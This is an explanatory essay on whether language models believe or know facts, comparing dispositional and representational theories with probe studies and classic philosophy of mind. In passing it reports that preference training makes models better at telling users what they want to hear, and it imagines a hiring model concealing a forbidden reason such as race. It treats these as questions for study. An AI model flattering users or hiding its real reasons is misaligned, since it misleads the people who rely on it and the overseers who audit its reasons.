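# Dispositional and representational accounts of what a language model knows

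## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, will usually answer correctly that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, and it is natural to say that the model knows this. Philosophers disagree about what such a claim means even when it concerns a person, and two of their answers matter most here. Dispositionalism holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and react as someone who believes it would. Representationalism holds that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content, playing the role of a belief. The difference seldom matters in practice for people, because nobody can look inside a person's brain and find a belief about Burundi. It matters more for language models, because researchers can record every number the program computes, and what they find does not always match the model's answers.

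In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking a man and then a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi", and Alice might fairly say that both knew. Shanahan doubts that "knew" means the same thing in the two cases, and thinks that a simple chatbot does not "really" know.

People can ask the chatbot about Burundi in many ways and check its answers. They can also use a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal numbers, to check whether the fact is represented there. Each test can succeed or fail, so there are four cases.

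| | A probe finds the fact | A probe does not find the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The model answers well** | It says Burundi, and the fact is readable inside | It says Burundi, and the fact is not readable inside |
| **The model answers badly** | It says Uganda, and the fact is readable inside all the same | It says Uganda, and the fact is not readable inside |

Dispositionalists and representationalists disagree mainly about cases where a model's answers and the probe results don't match. A model may answer well even though the probe can't recover the fact from its internal states, or answer badly even though the probe can. Interpreting either case requires some understanding of what happens between the question and the answer.

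### How a language model produces an answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model answers a question by doing this repeatedly. For example, given the prompt "The country to the south of Rwanda is", it predicts the next word, then the word after that.

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers (usually 12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft). At each layer, the program computes a new list for every position in the text, using earlier positions but not later ones. These new lists are called the model's hidden states, or activations. There is one for each layer and position, and in a large model each contains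 thousands of numbers.

The prompt doesn't mention Burundi, so that part of the answer has to come from the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that are learned in training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. The hidden states are what the model computes when it applies those parameters to a particular text. A fact can therefore be in the parameters but not show up in the hidden states until a prompt elicits it, and a researcher looking for it in the hidden states has to choose a prompt, a layer and a position to examine.

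A language model generates the next token from the hidden state at the last position, after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Anything the model has worked out elsewhere affects the answer only if it reaches that state. A fact can therefore be present in the model but absent from its output.

From that last hidden state the program computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

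$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with invented scores of 9 for Burundi, 7 for Uganda and 6 for Tanzania. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2, they are more even, at 63%, 23% and 14%. The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can instead always take the token with the highest score, a policy called greedy decoding.

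So a model can give Burundi a much higher probability than any other answer and still answer Uganda about one time in nine. *Inside-Out* (2025) used this to collect wrong answers to questions that a model probably could answer. It took questions the model got right under greedy decoding and sampled at high temperature until a wrong answer came out. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, and "answers badly" in the table has to mean that the model answers badly when asked many times.

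Questions that allow only YES or NO are simpler, because one number determines the answer. That number is the logit margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO. If the program must choose between the two and takes the higher score, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero.

A base model has only been trained to continue text, using an enormous amount of it. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and people's preferences between answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, remark that the preference stage makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. This is one reason not to treat an assistant's answers as a direct readout of its internal states.

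### What a probe reads and what AUC measures

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the truth of a sentence, from a model's hidden states. They run many true and false sentences through the model, record the hidden state for each, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Then they test it on new sentences. The probe's input is only the hidden state, not the words of the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

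In the running example, researchers would train the probe on other claims, then check whether it classifies "Burundi lies south of Rwanda" as true and "Burundi lies north of Rwanda" as false. A correct answer on one sentence is weak evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time. If a simple probe accurately separates true claims from false ones across wordings and subjects, the model has a clean representation of those facts, which is the demanding sense of "finds" in the table.

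Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random true case above a random false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. Suppose a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

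AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all six scores leaves it at 0.89, although anyone who counts scores above 0.5 as "true" would then call every statement true. An AUC below 0.5 means that the scores tend to put items in the wrong order. Laubrock had a small commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge whether people or AI systems had written a set of chat messages, and its confidence ratings had AUCs of 0.20 to 0.34, below the 0.5 expected from a judge with no information.

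A high AUC shows that information is there for an observer to read, but not what kind of information it is. For example, probes on the hidden states of Llama-2, an open model from 2023, predict the coordinates of places with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of around 0.9. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried the same with static word vectors, which need no language model and give each word one fixed list of numbers reflecting the words it tends to appear near. These reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. The language model does clearly better, but a probe that places Burundi south of Rwanda may still owe a good part of its success to the words that tend to appear near the two names in text.

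A high AUC also does not show that the model uses the information. Use is a further condition, which requires the representation to affect the model's output. Representationalists need this condition because, on their account, a belief has a function.

### What the two accounts make of the four cases

The easier mixed case to document is the one in which a probe can read a fact from a model's hidden states but the model answers badly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, on argument structures absent from the probe's training data. Laubrock found something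 similar with true and false statements, some of which contained a negation. In all six base models and their post-trained versions, probes read the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until post-training corrected the problem.

It is harder to establish that a model can answer well with nothing readable behind its answers, since a probe that finds nothing may be a poor probe or aimed at the wrong layer. The nearest result is from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, they measured how far the hidden state behind an answer drifts when the same question is asked in another wording, format, context or language. The drift varied a great deal across 16 models, even among questions the models had answered correctly. This shows that the support for a correct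 answer can be unstable, but it falls well short of showing that the support can be missing.

A dispositionalist goes by the answers, along with everything else the model does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists the dispositions that philosophers usually cite: assenting to the claim, showing surprise at evidence against it, accepting what follows from it, relying on it in one's plans. Suppose a model says Burundi, sends a driver south from Kigali to reach Bujumbura, and objects to a map with the two countries swapped. On this account it believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, whatever a probe finds. A model that gets all of this wrong does not believe it, and again the probe makes no difference. The hard part is a model that does well under one style of questioning and badly under another, because then someone has to decide which dispositions count. (There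 is also a stricter version. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls a dispositional account "wide" if it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and "narrow" if it leaves them out. On the wide version, good answers alone would not be enough.)

A representationalist attributes a belief to a model only if the model has the relevant internal representation and uses it. In Herrmann and Levinstein's version, the test is whether the model internally distinguishes true claims from false ones and uses that distinction to produce its output. If the model answers well and a probe finds the fact, it most likely passes, though someone should still check that it uses the representation. If it answers well and the probe finds nothing, the representationalist either doesn't attribute the belief or suspects that the probe has missed something. If it answers badly and the probe finds the fact, the verdict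 depends on what the representation does. A representation that shapes other outputs might well count as a belief that fails to affect this particular answer, but one that affects nothing is only a pattern that an outsider can read. If it answers badly and the probe finds nothing, neither the representational nor the dispositional account supports attributing the belief.

### Belief and knowledge, honesty and truthfulness

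Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, it is justified true belief, and most later accounts amend that definition but keep belief as a condition. A model might believe that Uganda lies south of Rwanda, but it could not know this, because Uganda lies to the north.

AI researchers often use "know" in a thinner sense, and some of their definitions settle the philosophical question in advance. For Villuri and colleagues, a model knows something to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the hidden states, and expresses it to the degree that its answers reveal it. This definition is clear and easy to apply, but it makes the model that said YES 1,200 times knowledgeable by stipulation, which a dispositionalist would deny. *Inside-Out* came closer to the dispositional view in choosing training examples for its probe, where it assumed that a model probably knows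 an answer if it gives that answer under greedy decoding. When two papers disagree about how much a model knows, it is worth first checking whether they mean the same thing by "know".

Honesty is saying what one believes, and truthfulness is saying what is true. A model that believes Uganda lies south of Rwanda and says so is honest but untruthful. If it has the same belief but says, to mislead, that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, which is true, it is dishonest but accidentally truthful.

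The choice of account matters in practice because calling a false answer a lie presupposes that the model believed otherwise. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that lets a language model interview job candidates, recommend whom to hire and give its reasons. If the stated reasons are false, the company needs to know whether the model is mistaken about its own reasons or is hiding one it should not have used, such as the candidate's race. Smolin and Wilder (2026) observe in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that people already define some harmful behaviours by the intent behind them, but lack a systematic way to test whether words like "belief" apply to language models.

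The model described earlier said YES 1,200 times, and 600 of those answers were false. If knowledge is whatever a probe can read, the model knew better almost every time, and its false answers sound like several hundred lies. A dispositionalist would say that the model had no opinion about any of the conclusions and so told no lies. A representationalist would first ask whether the verdict the probe read had any effect on what the model did. "Lie" seems to be the wrong word on all three views, because the model said YES just as readily when YES was correct. But an examiner who had tested it only on the invalid conclusions would have seen hidden states that marked the right answer and output that was wrong all 600 times.

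## Philosophical arguments about what belief is

Between the 1940s and the 1980s, philosophers developed most of the positions in this dispute while arguing about human belief. They often used the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge.

### Beliefs as stored representations

Most philosophers of mind favour representationalism. Jerry Fodor, who gave the best-known version, argued that people think in a "language of thought", an innate inner code shared by the whole species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer produces a sentence in machine language meaning that A1 holds the value 4. If a rule makes column B double column A, it then produces another, meaning that B1 holds 8. A robot that worked this way might store a sentence meaning that water is H2O and look it up whenever it needed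 the fact, and Fodor held that human thought works much like this.

The person must also use the sentence as a belief when drawing conclusions or making plans, since people can hope or doubt that there is beer in the fridge without believing it. Philosophers say that a sentence used this way is in a metaphorical "belief box".

One reason Fodor thought beliefs are stored as sentences is that anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi (both were ancient Chinese philosophers) can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. We would expect this if thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange. Other representationalists reply that maps have such parts too, and are easier to update. If you move a mountain north on a map, its distance from the coast changes automatically, whereas someone who stores sentences has to infer each consequence. But people's beliefs are often vague and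 inconsistent, which is hard to represent on a map.

Fred Dretske tried to explain how an inner state comes to be about anything. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this steers them downwards, away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. For Dretske, an organism represents that P if it has a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only when P holds, and the subsystem is in that state. A subsystem with a function can fail at it. If someone moved the same bacterium to the southern hemisphere, its magnet would lead it up into the oxygen. A state that tends to occur when P is true but lacks that function does not represent P. Dretske did not think bacteria have beliefs. He thought beliefs require many such systems working together, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour.

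Eric Schwitzgebel, the main recent defender of dispositionalism, has tried to pin down what the strongest form of representationalism is committed to. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, lists four theses:

- **Presence**: someone who believes P normally has a representation with exactly that content.
- **Discreteness**: the representation is either there or not there, and never, say, 23% there.
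- **Kinematics**: beliefs and desires produce actions and further beliefs by interacting causally, in virtue of their contents.
- **Specificity**: on any given occasion, particular representations do this work while closely related ones do not.

An opponent of representationalism wrote this list, and many representationalists would not accept all of it. It is still useful because most of the objections below target one particular thesis, and a representationalist can sometimes avoid the objection by giving up that thesis.

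### Beliefs as dispositions

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the usual starting point for dispositional accounts of belief. In Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so and object when others deny it, but is also prone to "skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Ruth Barcan Marcus later defended a version in which to believe is to be disposed to act as if some state of affairs obtains. The believer doesn't need to have an attitude to a sentence, so Marcus could attribute beliefs to animals that have no language.

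The standard objection to these views comes from Roderick Chisholm (1957). Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway station in 25 minutes. He is disposed to go and meet her only if he wants to see her and has roughly correct beliefs about how to get there. So a definition of his belief in terms of his behaviour has to refer to his desires and other beliefs, which it was supposed to do without.

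Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, accepts this point and gives up on the definition. He aims only to say when it is correct to attribute a particular belief to someone, and he can freely mention other beliefs in doing so. Each belief has what he calls a dispositional stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. In the beer example, some are behavioural, such as offering a beer to a thirsty guest; some are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house; and some are phenomenal (concerning conscious experience), such as feeling surprise if the shelf is empty. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match this stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and what counts as appropriate depends on why someone is asking.

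People can also have an excuse for not acting as a believer would. If Joe is stingy with his beer, or if speaking would set off a bomb, his silence does not count against his believing that the beer is there. Schwitzgebel admits that no rule separates excused failures from real ones, but as a rough guide he suggests asking whether the person would also fail to act like a believer in other situations. Once the bomb is gone, Joe will act like a believer again. If he denies having any beer for no reason, he will probably fail to act like a believer in other ways too.

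The word "dispositional" is also used in a sense that has little to do with this theory. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought crosses his mind only now and then. Philosophers say he has the belief occurrently while he is thinking it, and dispositionally (or as a standing belief) the rest of the time. Representationalists can easily accept this distinction, because they take a standing belief to be a stored representation and an occurrent belief to be one the mind has retrieved. A strict dispositionalist has more trouble with it, because a passing thought is an event and does not seem to be a disposition. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, uses the distinction to describe people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but often act otherwise. Their judgment when they speak does not match how they are generally disposed to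 act.

### Interpretationism and functionalism

Interpretationists also care about patterns of behaviour, but they ask whether attributing beliefs makes sense of the pattern. Daniel Dennett compared three ways of predicting what someone will do. Physics is enough to predict a diver's path to the water. Knowing what hearts are for helps to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. But if Heddy is boarding up her windows and stocking up on food, the practical way to predict what she will do next is to suppose that she believes a hurricane is coming and wants to be safe. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his view, to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that, of the three methods, only the intentional stance captures.

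Donald Davidson reached a similar position by imagining an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language and must work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together, from behaviour alone. Both philosophers accepted that two incompatible interpretations might fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. They count as evidence only what an outside observer could in principle use, whereas Schwitzgebel also counts private feelings, such as surprise that never shows.

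Functionalism is compatible with several of these views. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects, just as a device is a hard drive because of how it interacts with a computer, whatever it is made of. Seeing a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red, and that belief, together with a desire for a red shirt, causes someone to pick it up. Fodor was a functionalist who thought that representations play this role. Dennett was also a functionalist, but he thought that the states playing this role were part of the interpreter's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a dispositionalist can be seen as a functionalist who defines a belief only by its effects. Functionalism fits less well with Dretske's view, because two states could have the same causes and effects today but differ in the evolutionary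 or learning history that gave them their functions.

### Rudolfo and Block's machine

Suppose an alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Even if nobody knows what is inside his head, it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. Dispositionalists take this to show that the pattern of behavior is what matters for belief. Representationalists can reply that no creature could behave like that without inner representations. This may well be true, but a dispositionalist can agree and add that the representations matter only because they produce the pattern.

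The example works partly because it leaves out what happens inside Rudolfo. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) specifies the inner workings of a different imaginary case. Programmers write out every sensible typed conversation that would fit into an hour, and a machine stores them all. Whenever an examiner types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way as the present one and prints its next line. The machine converses sensibly for the full hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all it does is look things up.

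Nobody could build this machine. If the examiner had only 100 sensible things to type at each turn, the machine would need to cover 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, conversations by the fortieth turn, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable to serve as a counterexample, because his target was a claim about what intelligence is.

The example causes the most trouble for accounts that rely only on outward behaviour. A traditional dispositionalist or an interpretationist has to credit the machine with beliefs or find some relevant behaviour that it lacks. It cannot respond once the hour is up, but a bigger table would remove that limit. Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism can more easily deny that the machine has beliefs, because the machine presumably feels no surprise and draws no conclusions. Functionalists can point out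 that nothing inside it interacts the way beliefs and desires do.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it. His machine is not an argument for the language of thought, because there are many alternatives to a look-up table, and most do not involve storing a separate sentence for each belief.

### Actors and concealers

In the opposite kind of case, a person has a belief but does not act on it. A Muscovite in 1937 might have thought Stalin's purges were wrong but applauded them in public. An actor playing a loyal party member likewise gives speeches he does not believe. A representationalist can easily describe both as people whose outward behaviour does not match what is in their belief boxes.

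A dispositionalist has to look for other dispositions. The Muscovite would speak up if the danger passed, and the actor stops giving the speeches after the show. These answers work as long as the pretence has limits. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans" who feel pain but almost never show it, and Galen Strawson imagined beings who have beliefs about the weather but are built so that they can never act on them. Schwitzgebel replies that such beings would still have the relevant feelings and draw the relevant conclusions, and that if they did not, there would be no reason to think they believed anything.

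That reply seems right, but it relies on private dispositions to distinguish a perfect concealer from a true believer, so someone who can observe only behaviour can't tell the two apart. And anyone who doubts that a system has conscious experience, as many do with language models, can appeal only to its cognitive dispositions.

### Beliefs that nobody stored

Dennett also described a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early. Its programmers gave it many specific strategies, but none of them is a rule to do this, and the rule does not follow quickly from any they wrote. The habit comes from the way the strategies work together. A person could similarly have a belief that shows in everything they do without being explicitly represented anywhere inside them.

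If representationalists count the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early as a belief, they seem to concede that a pattern of behavior is enough for belief. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory requires a mind to represent the contents of its thoughts but not the rules by which it gets from one thought to the next. On this view, the program can bring its queen out early without believing that it should. This reply is reasonable for the chess program but less convincing for a manager who has never thought "women are bad at this job", yet whose hiring decisions all look as though he had.

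Tacit beliefs raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Schwitzgebel imagines Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end, and she can't have stored a separate representation for each. Representationalists usually respond by dividing beliefs into core beliefs, which the mind stores, and tacit beliefs, which it can quickly derive from the core ones. Cynthia might store only the belief that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door.

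Schwitzgebel thinks this gives up most of Presence. Even without the infinite series of numbers, Cynthia's beliefs about the beer can vary in location, brand, price, quantity and so on. Nine such variables with ten values each give a billion beliefs. Storing even 1% of them would take ten million representations about one shelf of beer, so nearly all of her beliefs must be tacit.

It is also hard to say what "swiftly derivable" should include. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because its digits add up to 4, but most people did not believe that until they did the sum. Worse, anything follows from a contradiction, so a person who had stored two conflicting representations might count as believing everything.

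A map would help with some of this, since one map of the fridge covers many facts about it. But a map also contains facts that its owner has never noticed. Someone can picture a triangular garden without believing that its angles add up to 180 degrees.

The representationalists Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum treat the distinction between stored and derived beliefs as empirical. Deriving a belief takes time, so people should be slower to agree that there are fewer than 127 planets than to agree that there are eight. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate this delay from the time it takes to understand a longer or odder sentence. Reaction times may therefore be a poor way to find the distinction, but it could still be real.

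Schwitzgebel's related objection to Specificity, which he calls the Problem of Causal Specification in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), seems stronger. When Cynthia gets up from the sofa, is it because she believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, or that there is something cheap to drink in the usual place? If Specificity is true, there must be an exact answer. Schwitzgebel finds this absurd, and it does seem odd to tell someone who gave the first explanation that the second was the true one.

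### Fading memories and divided minds

Schwitzgebel's original argument against representationalism was about beliefs that a person only partly has. His 2002 paper describes how he gradually forgot the telephone number of his old apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily. Later he needed some effort, and later still a prompt. In time he might only be able to pick it out from a list, and eventually not even that. The belief did not disappear at any one moment. He also did not simply become less confident, because with the right prompt he could be completely sure of the number, and without it he had no idea.

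In another case, Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana and criticises a friend whose daughter takes drugs. Yet she is suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel argues that once we have described what she is disposed to do, think and feel in each situation, no further question remains about whether she believes he smokes. A representation, in his view, would have to be either present or absent, and neither answer fits her.

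Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, deny that representationalists have to make this choice. Drawing on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, they distinguish between failing to store a representation and failing to access it. A man who can pick out the name of an old university friend, Konstantin, from a list still has the name stored, but his access to it has faded.

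They explain other cases differently. Antonio is sure of a higher power in church but doubtful in debates, and they think he has two contradictory beliefs, each of which guides him in its own setting. Ben reads in an email that a bridge is closed, then drives towards it the next morning, half asleep. On their account, he has a conscious belief about the bridge and something less accessible that keeps him on his usual route. Patients with blindsight can respond to objects they say they cannot see, which shows that information can guide behaviour without reaching consciousness.

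In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) does not accept that people have contradictory beliefs. He compares having them to being an extravert and an introvert at the same time. A person can have some dispositions of each kind, but not the whole profile of both. If psychologists find contradictory representations in someone's head, he is willing to say that the person has them, but he adds that "representation is not belief".

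The representationalists have the stronger argument in one respect. "He matches the stereotype partly" describes Antonio, Ben and the man who has half forgotten Konstantin's name equally well, but a reminder would help Ben and the forgetful man and not Antonio. The distinction between storage and access helps to explain why. But Moore and Botterill also say that a representation may work only in certain circumstances or for certain parts of the mind, and that no rule fixes the point at which the person "really believes". Having granted that, they no longer disagree with Schwitzgebel about whether Geraldine believes that her son smokes, but about how to explain her case.

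### Why the dispositions go together

A woman who says that there is beer in the fridge also tends to look there when she wants one, and to be surprised if it is gone. These are different dispositions, and something has to explain why they usually occur together. Representationalists explain it by a common cause, a stored representation that speech, planning and expectation all draw on. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalists have no comparable explanation. A glass breaks because it is fragile and something hits it. In the same way, they say, a disposition to fetch beer needs a mental event to trigger it, and the obvious candidate is the activation of a representation.

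Defenders of representational accounts also cite a card-sorting experiment from the 1950s. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of the cards that were not diamonds and not hearts. The two piles contain the same cards, but people represent the tasks differently, and the second representation includes two negations that take extra effort. Saying that believing the second instruction just is being disposed to sort slowly and badly would only restate the result.

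Schwitzgebel grants that explanatory depth is a virtue, but only when the deeper explanation is true. Suppose someone insisted that every extravert has an internal switch set to "E", because otherwise nothing would explain why extraverts behave as they do. Something inside extraverts does explain their behaviour, but that is no reason to believe in the switch. Likewise, he argues, something inside people who believe P explains their behaviour, but that is no reason to think they all have an internal representation of P. A dispositionalist can accept that such representations might exist, as long as they aren't part of the definition of belief.

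The two sides are closer here than their titles suggest. The card experiment is good evidence that structured representations affect how people carry out a task, but much weaker evidence that every belief has its own representation, which Schwitzgebel denies. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2016) says he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers could point to a particular structure and show that it is what people have when they believe that their daughter is at school.

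Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that if the best science of belief explains it in terms of representations, then beliefs are representations, whatever ordinary speakers mean by "belief".

Moore and Botterill raise a different objection, a stronger version of Chisholm's. They argue that most beliefs have no stereotype to match. The belief that it is raining has one, because most people like to stay dry. But someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning might leap out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether there is a train to catch. And the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena disposes most people to do nothing, except perhaps to say so in a quiz. On their view, beliefs are information, and what people do with information depends on everything else about them. Defining a belief by its typical effects would therefore be like defining the distance between two towns by how long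 the journey takes by various means of transport.

This argument is persuasive about outward behaviour but less so about Schwitzgebel's full list, which includes cognitive dispositions. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will conclude that he did not die in Paris, will be puzzled by a plaque that says he did, and will expect a biography of him to end on an island. None of these dispositions depends on wanting to win a quiz. Moore and Botterill would call them effects of the belief, while Schwitzgebel would say they are part of what the belief is, so finding more of them would not refute either view.

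In *Lack of Attitude*, Crane and Farkas (2026) reject both positions. They suggest that when people attribute a belief to someone, they are using a simplified model of that person's unconscious dispositions, and that this model can be useful even if no robust, lasting state corresponds to it.

### Networks that store everything together

All of this assumes that people have beliefs. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that people might not have any if the mind works like a certain kind of neural network. The view that people have no beliefs is called eliminativism, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe in *Belief* (2025) as the claim that the word "belief", like "witch" and "phlogiston", refers to nothing.

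Ramsey, Stich and Garon begin their argument with common sense, which they say takes beliefs to be separate states that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and that can cause things individually. They called this propositional modularity. Suppose Alice believes that she can check her email at the office and also that she can talk to her research assistant there. Either belief would give her a reason to go, but people think it makes sense to say that today she went because of the email, and that the other belief, though she had it, played no part.

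They then trained a small network to judge 16 simple statements, such as that dogs have fur, as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it learned all 16 statements. No part of it stored just one statement, because each statement depended on many connections, all of which helped with many other statements. When they trained another network on the same 16 statements and one more, that fish have eggs, the connection strengths differed throughout, and no part of the new network could be identified as the added belief. They concluded that if human memory works like this, no separate state in Alice's head is her belief about the email, and common sense is wrong about what causes people to act.

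Ramsey, Stich and Garon's conclusion holds only if human thought works like their network, which had just four hidden units. Fodor, for one, did not think it does. Andy Clark and Paul Smolensky accepted the network but argued that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked for beliefs at the wrong level. Two networks can have quite different connection strengths and still respond to similar inputs in similar ways, and a mathematical description of those responses might pick out something that corresponds to a single belief. Inspecting connections one by one could then miss a belief, just as inspecting transistors could miss a word processor. Researchers would have to check each network to see whether such a description exists.

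Dennett replied that common sense does not require beliefs to be separate inner causes. A dispositionalist can say the same. The network reliably classifies "dogs have fur" as true, and if belief is a pattern of dispositions, it does not matter that the same connections also support its answers about cats and fish. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated this argument and answered that such dispositions are not separate and independently active causes, which they thought common sense requires.

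Schwitzgebel's example of Cynthia and Ramsey, Stich and Garon's example of Alice therefore support opposite conclusions about whether one particular belief among several causes an action. It is hard to believe that exactly one of a billion nearly identical beliefs about beer got Cynthia off the sofa, and we can drop that idea without giving up any part of common sense. Alice's reasons are quite different from each other, and people want to know which of them moved her. But a dispositionalist can also distinguish between them by asking what she would have done in other circumstances. If Alice would have stayed at home had the email server been down, and would have gone in whether or not her assistant was there, then she went for the email, however her brain stores her beliefs.

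## What it would take for a language model to believe or know a fact

A correct answer from a language model shows that someone can learn the fact from the model, which is not the same as the model knowing it. Almost any large model will say that Paris is the capital of France, so it is natural to say that it knows this, and nearly all philosophers hold that knowing something involves believing it. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) finds this argument for model beliefs too simple. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Shanahan likewise says that an encyclopedia "contains" knowledge, but that "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" is a figure of speech.

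The argument has another weak point, because some philosophers deny that knowing requires believing.

### Knowing without believing

In 1966 Colin Radford described a student, Jean, who is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him when Elizabeth I died, he says 1603. He thinks he is guessing, and is surprised to learn that he got this and many other dates right. Radford thought that Jean knew the date but did not believe it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory on, and Radford answered that perhaps it was clear.

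In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) gave people on a university campus a similar story. Kate has studied hard and recited the date to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics and writes "1603" as a guess. Of the 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, 37% said yes. Across five such stories, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief.

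This is modest evidence. When asked whether Kate "thought" that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes, perhaps because some people took "thought" to mean "guessed". A defender of the standard view can also say that Kate has a standing belief that panic stops her from retrieving. That is plausible for Kate, who will probably remember the date on her way home, but less so for Jean, who would have said the day before that he had no idea.

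Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel prefer an ability account, which they take from Ryle. On this account, knowing something means having the capacity to get it right, and believing it means tending to act on it. Someone can know how to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Kate likewise has the capacity to produce the date, if "1603" came to her from studying and not by luck.

A language model could meet this standard fairly easily. Suppose it says that Burundi lies south of Rwanda when asked plainly, but names Uganda under most other wordings. It may have the capacity to answer correctly without the tendency to do so, and so know the fact without believing it. The standard would need limits, though, or a model would know everything that a user could get it to repeat. The right answer must come from what the model learned in training, not from chance in sampling tokens, and the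 prompt must not supply it.

Reliabilism makes different demands. Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot justify it. A model would not need to cite an atlas, but whatever produces its answer would have to be right about questions of that kind nearly all the time. It is hard to say what "that kind" is. If a model is right about 99% of borders but only 60% of African geography, its answer about Burundi belongs to both groups. (The same difficulty arises for people, and philosophers call it the generality problem.)

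Dretske, whose theory of knowledge belongs to this family, held that a state carries the information that P only if P is certain given that state and suitable background conditions, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Other philosophers require only that the state make P more probable. Dretske's standard seems too strict for a program that learned from text with mistakes in it, though most people also learned geography from sources that contain mistakes.

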